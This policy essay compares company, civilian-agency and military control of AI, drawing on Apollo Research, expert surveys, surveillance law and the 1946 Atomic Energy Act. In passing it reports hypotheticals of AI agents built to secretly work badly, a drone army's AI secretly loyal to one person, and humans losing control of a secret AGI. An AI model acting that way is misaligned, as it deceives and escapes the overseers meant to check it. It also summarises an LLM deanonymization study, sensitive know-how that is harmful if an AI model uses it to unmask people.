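Outsiders can test a model once it goes on sale, but until then they depend on what the company tells them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examine this period in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They call it internal deployment, when a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect this stage, which all frontier models go through, to get longer, and they expect some models never to leave it.

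Companies have two incentives to keep a model to themselves. AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do research may be worth more improving its successor than answering customers' questions. Selling the model would also show competitors what it can do. Stix and colleagues think this could create a "winner takes all" contest, in which the company with the best automated researchers uses them to build better ones and pulls further ahead. A company might gain a great deal of economic and political power this way before anyone outside it noticed.

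Companies publish very little about their internal models, and Stix and colleagues found no public evidence either way on whether companies use these models with weaker safeguards. The law may already cover some internal use, since the word "deploy" could usually be read to include it in more than 20 American and European legal texts, some of them only proposals. The voluntary scheme in Trump's June 2026 order is less promising because its 30 days are counted back from the model's release to other partners, so it doesn't reach a model that is never released.

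On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and declined to say exactly when they made the discoveries.

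So for some time the staff of two private companies had knowledge that any intelligence agency would want, and outsiders can't find out for how long. By their own account, the companies reported it promptly and restricted access to it. They also had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would have helped attackers. But they mentioned no law that obliged them to tell anyone. A less scrupulous company might have kept quiet or sold what it knew.

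The episode supports the case against private power less than it first appears to. Two companies made their discoveries separately, so neither had a monopoly. The knowledge also didn't stay private. On 2 December the National Security Agency was already urging a faster move to the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the Trump administration coordinated what they told the public after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. By then part of the Pentagon also knew about the weaknesses, but the public still couldn't see them, which may not reassure someone who objects to companies having such knowledge.

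### Influence over the rules

Carvalho expects AI companies to use their new wealth to lobby, as other rich industries do, and to spend it on political patronage and changing public opinion. He cites research showing that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than other people. He gives no figures for what AI companies spend, so this part of the argument rests on how other industries have behaved.

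Carvalho puts more weight on what governments already want. Politicians need economic growth and don't want to fall behind China, which gives them reason, even without bribes, to exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy. He counts Trump's cancellation of Biden's AI order as an early sign. Later, if AI replaces many workers, income tax receipts will fall just as more people need support. The government would then have to raise money from the AI companies, which could bargain over how it was spent.

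Events since then only partly fit this view. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to switch off two of its products, which an administration captured by the industry is unlikely to have done. But Amazon reportedly raised the alarm that led to the order, so the order may show that a large company can get the government's attention when others can't.

Carvalho's most serious claim is that AI could end elites' dependence on workers. He argues that European elites gave up some of their wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest and needed people to work. A strike could close a factory, and a modern economy needed healthy, educated employees. If AI and robots did the work, their owners would lose their material interest in everyone else's schooling, health or consent. Universal basic income, which many people hope will replace wages, would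 then depend on the goodwill of people with no need to pay it. But Carvalho says this danger doesn't depend on how concentrated the AI market is. A thousand competing AI companies could make workers just as dispensable, and so could a government with its own models. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to worry about AI and democracy in general than about large companies in particular.

### A state that depends on its suppliers

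A government can become as dependent on an AI supplier as the accounting firm was. Carvalho thinks Washington will finance the leading developers and protect them from foreign spies, much as Aschenbrenner recommended. He also expects it to restrict competition among them. Competition reduces the profits that attract investment, tempts firms to take risks with safety, and spreads money across many decent models, whereas a race against China seems to call for one outstanding model. Carvalho sees the beginnings of this in Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025.

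In Carvalho's scenario, the favoured companies gradually merge with the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors into what he calls the "AI complex". It could punish people and firms by refusing them access to the best models, or by supplying them with AI agents that secretly worked badly, which the victims would find hard to prove. Foreign countries would be especially exposed. He compares a cut-off to a labour strike launched from abroad, against which a country without its own AI would have little defence.

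For now, the Pentagon's dependence on any one AI supplier is limited, as its quick agreement with OpenAI showed. A government can manage three interchangeable suppliers much more easily than one it can't replace.

Carvalho's account also changes the question of whether companies or the security state are the greater danger, because each strengthens the other. He writes that concentrated corporate power would be even more dangerous if an authoritarian state co-opted it. That supports dealing with private concentration early, since a would-be autocrat could take over two or three companies more easily than fifty. But in his account the government causes much of this concentration by choosing which companies to fund and protect. His reasoning therefore gives grounds to be wary of state support for a national champion, even when that support is meant to keep AI safe.

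### What 272 experts feared

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how this danger compares with others. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

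Power centralisation came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order means very little. On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or 11% with precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

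The study didn't ask participants whether companies or governments are the bigger threat, so its 18% figure doesn't support either side. Its definition refers to "concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", especially those that own powerful AI or have access to it, which could describe either a monopoly or a military government. The same category includes the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who worried mainly about inequality would also have raised the score. Some participants clearly had companies in mind. One wrote that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

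Some caution is also needed about what the number does measure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. They also list power centralisation among the risks on which the panel disagreed more, since there is no historical rate for such catastrophes. The study is good evidence that specialists rank the problem among the worst, but the exact probability is much less reliable.

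### How quickly rivals catch up

Much of the case for worrying about private companies in particular weakens if competitors can catch up easily. The news about cryptography prompted Raschka to measure how long this takes. He looks up an open-weight model's score on a common index, then finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because no better open model had come out since.

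Other major open-weight models were also two to six months behind at release, with no obvious trend since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The Chinese results are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever owns the chips wins, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if they rent more abroad, they have stayed close with far less hardware than their American rivals.

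In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. This weakens Carvalho's hold-up scenario, because if Anthropic tried to take most of what a customer had saved, the customer could switch to a model a few months older that anyone can download.

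The price of AI is also falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

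Low prices protect customers, but they are poor evidence of an open market. OpenAI made both models in that example. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading companies, because their own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability. The 13-fold figure also covers only the cost of running a model, not the cost of training a new frontier model, and Anthropic's leases suggest that staying at the frontier is still extremely expensive.

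Carvalho took the possibility of an open market seriously as soon as DeepSeek-R1 appeared. He accepts that if anyone could build and run advanced AI cheaply, the leading companies could no longer coerce people by cutting off their access. He still expects some concentration. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, investors thought that makers of network equipment, such as Cisco, would earn the largest profits, but Google, Facebook and Amazon earned them by building on top of the network. Companies that build on top of AI models could come to dominate in a similar way, and the government could also shut out newcomers by restricting powerful models on security grounds.

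### If AI speeds up AI research

Stix and colleagues' "winner takes all" contest is the main reason to doubt that followers will stay only a few months behind. If a leader is three months ahead and its AI researchers double its pace while the follower continues as before, then after one year the leader has made two years' progress at the old speed and the follower has made one. The follower now needs another 15 months to reach the leader's current position, so the gap has grown fivefold, and it keeps growing.

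Companies are trying to bring this about. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. But the example assumes the follower gains nothing from AI. A follower can use its own models for research, or download somebody else's, and it can learn from whatever the leader releases. Several companies could also speed up together, which would leave a small group in front instead of one winner. Raschka's gaps haven't widened, even though AI has become much better at programming since 2024.

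Those gaps may be misleading because they compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, open models would appear to catch up while falling further behind. Cloutier and colleagues also warn that each benchmark suits only its own period, so a fixed set is a poor way to track the gap over several years. In addition, no general index measures whether a model can find a flaw in the world's cryptography.

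Three months can be a long time for somebody who knows of a flaw that others don't, even if it is a short wait for a customer who wants a cheaper substitute. Anthropic and OpenAI have hurried to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems, but still expect the work to take until the first half of 2027. If open models catch up on this kind of work as fast as they have on benchmarks, strangers could find the same weaknesses before many organisations have fixed them. Quick imitation would end the companies' exclusive knowledge by making it available to everyone, including criminals.

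## The case that government or military control is more dangerous

Those who fear government control most start from the state's existing powers to jail people, tax them, spy on them and use force. AI in the state's hands strengthens police, spies and soldiers who already have legal authority over everyone in the country. A company with the same AI would hold a new power alongside the state. If it secretly knew how to break the world's cryptography, for example, it could do great harm, but it couldn't arrest anyone.

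People can also leave a company more easily than a state. A customer who distrusts one AI supplier can switch to another, while a citizen who distrusts the government has to find another country that will accept them. But leaving protects only customers, not people whose employer or bank uses the model. Carvalho's accounting firm shows how costly leaving can become even for a customer.

Another worry is that government control of AI passes to each new president, so people who support a government AI programme because they trust the current one are also handing it to later ones. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later a critic of its treatment of Anthropic, said in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026) that as an official he used to admit to foreign governments that American policy swings wildly every four years. He would then suggest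 they think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which he described as far more stable. The rules can change just as quickly. Biden issued safeguards for the use of AI in national security in 2024, and the Trump administration rescinded them on 5 June 2026, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. However, voters can also remove a bad government, which they can't do to Anthropic's founders.

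### Thierer's case against government control

In June 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published Adam Thierer's broad case against government control. He was responding to ideas from Sanders and the administration for public stakes in AI companies. Thierer treats outright ownership ("hard" nationalisation) and equity stakes or profit-sharing ("soft" nationalisation) as versions of the same mistake. He predicts that they would reduce innovation, increase cronyism, weaken the country's position against foreign rivals and threaten free speech.

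The arguments about cronyism and speech bear most directly on governance risk, and Thierer supports them with cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to regulate airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to help fix it, concluded that airlines had such entrenched influence over the board that only abolishing it would help passengers. More recently, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' comments about Trump. Thierer expects officials with similar influence over an AI company to pressure it over what its models tell people.

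In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add that a government with shares in an AI company would be regulating a business whose profits it wanted to increase. Competitors could never be sure whether a decision against them was about safety or about the government's investment. After the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009, both companies faced political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close.

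These writers mainly criticise civilian government, meaning elected politicians and the agencies under them. Thierer says little about the armed forces. In his most worrying example, Carr needed only the power to threaten a licence, not ownership. This is awkward for Thierer, who recommends generally applicable regulation as the sensible alternative. The examples suggest that the danger comes from discretion, an official's freedom to punish one company for one thing it said. A law that applies equally to every developer and allows appeals to a court gives officials much less of this freedom than a golden share or a vague licensing power.

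The other two harms, slower innovation and a smaller lead over China, wouldn't make it harder to discover or stop an abuse of AI. Thierer also assumes that the market will stay competitive enough to offer people many models with different views. If two or three companies supplied almost everyone, their executives could narrow what people read without government involvement.

### When reading everyone's data becomes cheap

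The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) that spying "has always been limited by the need for human labor". The internet made it easy to record where people went and what they bought, but understanding their conversations still took a person's time. In a New York Times interview excerpted in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), Ball recalled an intelligence agency's estimate that it would need eight million analysts to process everything it collected in a year. He was quoting from memory and couldn't name the agency, but even a much smaller figure would exceed the federal workforce.

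The law has protected Americans less than this shortage of analysts has. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. But agencies say the rule doesn't apply to data they buy. FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress in March that the bureau buys Americans' data from brokers, according to Salon (2026). The military buys data from brokers too. Just Security cites a 2020 report that the US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide.

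Older software could combine purchased data, but mostly by matching names or phone numbers across sets of records, and an analyst first had to sort the information into categories. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read messages, transcripts and reports without that sorting. It can link two accounts because their owners write alike or mention the same former job. An analyst can also search for everyone with a certain characteristic, such as being likely to join a protest, instead of starting with a suspect.

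One experiment shows how cheaply AI can now identify the people behind online accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description based on each person's posts and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours. The test was easier than real cases, because people who link to their own LinkedIn pages aren't trying very hard to stay anonymous.

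During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrators at home, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the experiment's prices, AI agents could try to identify 100,000 anonymous accounts for at most $400,000. A name is only part of a file, and fewer attempts would succeed against people who were careful. If the AI agents did as well as they did in the experiment, they would also name the wrong person more than 7,000 times, and some of those people could end up on a watchlist without ever learning why.

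AI could also weaken the rules for data that intelligence agencies already hold. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* describes three of them:

- Agencies must generally delete Americans' messages after five years unless a senior official finds in writing that they have intelligence value. A model could draft these findings faster than any official could read them properly.
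- Reports replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst must make a formal request to see the name. A model might work out who the person is from the rest of the report, with no request on record.
- Some searches for Americans leave a record that inspectors can check, because an analyst has to type in a name or an address. A model that searches by meaning can find the same person without one.

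Little is public about how the agencies use the models, so these are predictions about what the models make possible. The article is mainly about the Pentagon and the secrecy around its programmes, but its companion piece points out that the civilian departments of Justice and Homeland Security have so far led the administration's actions against its opponents. The argument from labour costs therefore applies to any part of the state that can both read people's files and punish them.

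Private companies are also part of the problem, because phone apps and data brokers collect most of this information before any agency buys it. A company could run the same AI agents on it and use the results to manipulate customers or blackmail a critic, but it can't lawfully search a home, deport somebody or put them in prison.

### Secret projects and national races

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to secrecy itself. In the 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that the first developer of AGI will hide it for months while using it to speed up research. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

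Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would make two dangers worse. Humans would be more likely to lose control of the AI because scientists outside the project couldn't point out its mistakes. Power would also become more concentrated, because the public and most of Congress wouldn't know there was anything to object to. This objection differs from Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's objection to centralisation because it applies to several secret projects as much as to one.

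His argument applies to companies too, since a company can also keep its best model to itself, but military control would probably make the secrecy stricter. An employee who reveals a company's secrets risks a lawsuit, while one who reveals classified information can go to prison, and outside experts need a security clearance to examine it. Aschenbrenner would answer that an open project hands its work to China. That is a good reason to guard the weights and training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide what a model can do or how it behaved in safety tests, which a project could publish without revealing how to build the model.

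Other critics object to the language of national security because it makes haste seem necessary. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should measure a danger, but in a democracy they shouldn't decide how much of it the public must accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit equal to the risks people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths per million people a year.

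Governments haven't agreed on any comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have stepped in, citing a race with China to justify putting unreliable models into defence systems where an enemy could exploit their flaws. They criticise hasty military adoption and the companies promoting it, but they trust the armed forces' established engineering standards more than the companies' newer practices. They want AI to meet those standards and think many current systems would fail.

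Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise any state that races to build superintelligence, whether soldiers or civilians run the project. For the sake of argument, they accept Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would decide wars, and they assume that governments know this. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they warn that a rival that expected to lose might attack before the work was finished. If the project survived, its managers would have to control a system able to defeat a superpower's army. If they succeeded, the system would probably give them more power at home than Congress and the courts could check. Racing worsens the risks of losing control and of concentrating power, because a government in a hurry has less time for safety and more reason to keep the public out.

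Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Inspections could solve a trust dilemma by showing each side that the other had stopped. This part of their argument is less convincing than their warning, because it assumes that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, yet the companies nearest to building superintelligence train commercial models in commercial data centres.

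Talk of a race can also strengthen private companies. An article in Lawfare collects statements by American politicians and lobbyists who cite competition with China as a reason to regulate AI less, along with advertisements that used the same argument for a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) considers it misleading to treat companies' competition for market share as a contest between their countries, and harmful to other nations, which come to think they must pick a side. The effect of this language is hard to measure, because two rival powers would probably compete over a useful military technology whatever anyone called it. But it can push policy towards either military control or leaving companies alone, so it is a concern in both cases.

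### Voters, courts and soldiers who refuse

Defenders of government control reply that a government answers to voters, courts and a legislature, while a company's board answers to its owners. This is the best reason to prefer government control, and it explains why even AI companies say they want elected representatives to decide on the most serious risks. The strength of the argument depends on which part of the government has control, and the American arrangement changed in June 2026.

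On 29 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving a reason. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown". By then President Trump had removed both Democratic commissioners and left their seats empty.

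The ruling makes it much harder for Congress to create an expert AI commission that a president can't control. The court has left the Federal Reserve's independence in place for now, but Roberts treated the central bank as a special case. In his view, presidential control improves accountability because voters know whom to blame. But voters choose a president only every four years. Between elections, the president may come close to personally controlling a civilian AI agency, though the agency would still have to defend its decisions in court.

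Congress and the courts have also left gaps. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying some kinds of data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. Executive Order 12333, which governs much American spying abroad, allows agencies to collect communications in bulk without court supervision. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

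Another reply is that the armed forces of a democracy have a long tradition of lawful obedience. Officers learn that they must refuse a clearly illegal order, and AI companies have no equivalent tradition. This argument deserves weight, but the Army's spying during the Vietnam War shows its limits. Soldiers trained to refuse an obvious crime may still carry out an abuse that their superiors present as routine intelligence work. Company employees have a different protection because, unlike soldiers, they can resign at once.

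AI could also remove the people on whom this restraint depends. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. If its AI were secretly loyal to one person, nobody in the chain of command could do anything about it. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch that a judge could use. Without a check like that, the good habits that give us reason to trust today's armed forces would be a poor reason to trust an automated force.

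### A company, an agency and a military programme

The three tests of governance risk give different results for each kind of controller.

| | Frontier company | Civilian agency | Military programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders find out? | Partly. They can test released models, and some states require safety disclosures | Usually. It has to defend its rules in public and in court, though it can also act by private letter | Often not. Classification hides most of the work |
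| Can anyone stop it? | Yes. A government can do so within hours | Yes. A court can block it, Congress can change the law, and the president can dismiss its leaders | The president can. Congress can cut off the money if it knows enough to object |
| Can anyone undo the result? | Usually, but not once it has published a model's weights | Usually. A later government can repeal a rule or restore a product | Sometimes. Congress can end a programme, but nobody can reverse a killing |

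A company does better on the first test than it used to. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, which Amodei says Anthropic supported. Even with these laws, outsiders rely heavily on what a company chooses to test and report. On the second test, the company is the easiest of the three to stop. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. The public couldn't see the evidence behind the order, which is a weakness in the agency.

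For a military programme, the first test matters most. The NSA, the military's largest intelligence agency, secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke the law to reveal it. Congress restricted the programme only after that disclosure, and later ended it. A secret AI project could do much more in the same time, and if AI did most of the work, fewer people would be able to reveal it.

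These comparisons support the view that military control is more dangerous, as long as the state remains stronger than the company. A government can stop a company from outside, but a government that misuses AI has to be stopped by its own courts, legislators, officials and soldiers, or by voters at the next election. This advantage of corporate control disappears if a company becomes too powerful for the state to coerce, which worries Smith and Aschenbrenner. Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control and that each needs checks on its power. As head of a frontier company, Amodei has an interest in avoiding government control of it, but the point about checks holds regardless. If the Pentagon took over Anthropic, the country would lose a company that can refuse the Pentagon, and the government would be overseeing its own AI work.

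## How nuclear technology was governed, and how far AI resembles it

In 1945 and 1946 Americans argued about whether the military should control atomic energy, which Aschenbrenner and Thompson both treat as a model for AI. The Army ran the nuclear work for a little over four years and then handed it to a civilian agency. Civilian agencies have developed the country's nuclear weapons ever since, though the armed forces now hold most of the finished ones. People who compare AI to nuclear technology often assume instead that the armed forces kept control of nuclear technology.

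### The Army and its contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in 1942 to develop and build the atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy, the project separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium in reactors at Hanford in Washington State and designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. It employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, roughly $40 billion in today's prices. The Department of Energy compares the project's payroll and plant to those of the car industry.

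Most of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project were civilians. The Army paid for the plants, set the goals and guarded the secrets, while companies and universities did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. Even in its most military phase, the nuclear programme was closer to Aschenbrenner's joint venture than to an operation staffed by soldiers.

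The bomb was still under military control, because the contractors and scientists had no say in what the government did with it. In July 1945 a group of project scientists petitioned President Truman, arguing that an atomic attack on Japan could not be justified unless the United States first published its peace terms in detail and gave Japan a chance to surrender. The Army Air Forces dropped two bombs the next month.

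### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

The War Department began planning how to govern nuclear technology in peacetime before the war ended. Its lawyers first proposed a nine-member commission with four seats for the armed forces. The version that reached Congress on 3 October 1945, the May-Johnson bill, had a part-time commission and left daily business to an administrator and a deputy, either of whom could be a military officer.

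General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill along with two of the government's leading scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They argued that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. They had put up with military control of research during the war and now wanted to exchange findings freely. Under the bill, anyone who broke its security rules could get ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

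The House committee allowed one day of hearings. The historian Stephanie Hinnershitz describes in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* how Leo Szilard and other scientists then went to Washington, set up a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won support from women's organisations, trade unions and farmers. They got a second day of hearings. In a petition, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the new commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could hide the policies that people might want to criticise. Kokotajlo objects to secret AI projects for much the same reason.

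Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the May-Johnson bill in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman, who had asked Congress to pass it quickly, withdrew his support. McMahon and his allies presented the dispute as one between civilians and soldiers. That slightly exaggerates the difference, since civilians could also have run the commission the bill proposed. Its opponents worried that officers could dominate the commission from the inside while secrecy kept everyone else out.

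### The McMahon bill and the Vandenberg amendment

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December 1945. It gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners, and an early version promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge. *The Manhattan Project* records that Groves thought the bill's security was weak and the military's role too small, and that he objected to civilian custody of the weapons.

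In February 1946 news broke that Canada had uncovered Soviet spies and arrested 22 people. Congress then toughened the bill, removing its promise of free information and renaming the section "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Time's *THE CONGRESS* reported that the senators on McMahon's committee all wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. The senators disagreed about whether civilians or the military should guard it. The scientists largely got the civilian control they wanted, but lost much of the openness they had sought.

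Vandenberg supplied the compromise on the military's role, a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy departments. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the civilian commission had to consult this committee about bombs, material for military research and secrecy, and keep it fully informed. If the committee objected to a decision, it could go to the secretaries of War and the Navy. Either secretary could then appeal to the president, whose decision was final. The armed forces had no vote on the commission. The House wanted to give them a seat, but the senators held out and the House backed down, Time reported that summer.

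Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

### What the Act put in the state's hands

The civilians inherited what Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed, part 2* describes as a virtual government monopoly. Under the Act, it covered every stage of production:

- A mine owner could dig up uranium or thorium, but nobody could transfer it after that without a licence, except in small quantities.
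- The commission owned every plant that could make fissionable material, meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.
- The commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country. A laboratory could hold some with permission, though never enough for a bomb, and could not own any of it.
- The commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which the president had to renew at least once a year. The president could order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

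Congress also limited private rights in nuclear inventions. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material, and the Act revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to describe it to the commission, generally within 60 days, unless a patent application already described it. Inventors could apply for an award. Civilian inventions remained patentable, but the commission could declare one to be of public interest and let its licensees use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

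The secrecy rules went further than ordinary classification, in which an official decides that a particular document is secret. Under the Act, all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was "restricted data" unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret", because the rule covered an idea from the moment somebody had it, even if that person had never seen a government file. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face execution if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate contractors' employees before they could see restricted data.

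The government tested the limits of this rule in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

Congress gave itself a way to watch the commission. The Act created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber, no more than five from the same party, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The commission also had to report to Congress twice a year, and courts could review its decisions. Time described the joint committee, the military liaison committee and a civilian advisory board as the commission's "check and conscience". The public learned little, but some legislators could find out what the commission was doing. This was better than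 the scientists who opposed the May-Johnson bill had feared, although the joint committee also did much of its work in secret.

One clause required the commission to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the licensed activity might help create a private monopoly. The drafters evidently thought a state monopoly over the dangerous part of an industry could coexist with competition in the rest.

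### Civilian control of a mostly military programme

The change of command made little difference at the plants at first, according to Y-12's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*. Private contractors still ran them in government-owned buildings. The Act required contractors to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting any work.

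The work also remained largely military. In its early years the commission concentrated on designing and making nuclear weapons and on reactors for naval vessels. Buck, a historian of the commission, credits this work with producing sophisticated weapons and making a fleet of nuclear submarines possible. Moving the programme to civilians changed who was accountable for it much more than what the plants produced. Someone who objects to what military AI would do, rather than to who would be in charge of it, therefore has little reason to be reassured by a civilian agency.

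Civilians did not keep the weapons for long, either. Wellerstein (2018), in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, distinguishes custody, or physical access to the weapons, from authority to use them. Under Truman, the commission held almost the whole stockpile because officials feared that the military might use it too soon. From Eisenhower onwards, the armed forces obtained custody of nearly every weapon, but they still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use one. Wellerstein adds that the Act contains no rule on who may order the use of a nuclear weapon, so the best-known restraint in American nuclear policy, the need for presidential authority, does not come from the law that established civilian control.

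In 1954 Congress loosened the government's monopoly on civilian nuclear technology. A new Atomic Energy Act allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. Companies were slow to do so because accidents at research reactors had frightened them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and enforced its safety rules. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the rules were too weak, including those on radiation protection. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and divided its work between a development agency and a separate regulator.

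### AI and the atom compared

AI differs from the technology that Congress nationalised in 1946 in most of the ways that made nationalisation possible.

| | Nuclear technology in 1946 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | A secret government project that built on published physics | Mostly companies, building on published research |
| Civilian use | Hardly any | Most of it |
| Weapon and industry | A bomb needs purer material than a power station does | One model can repair software or attack it |
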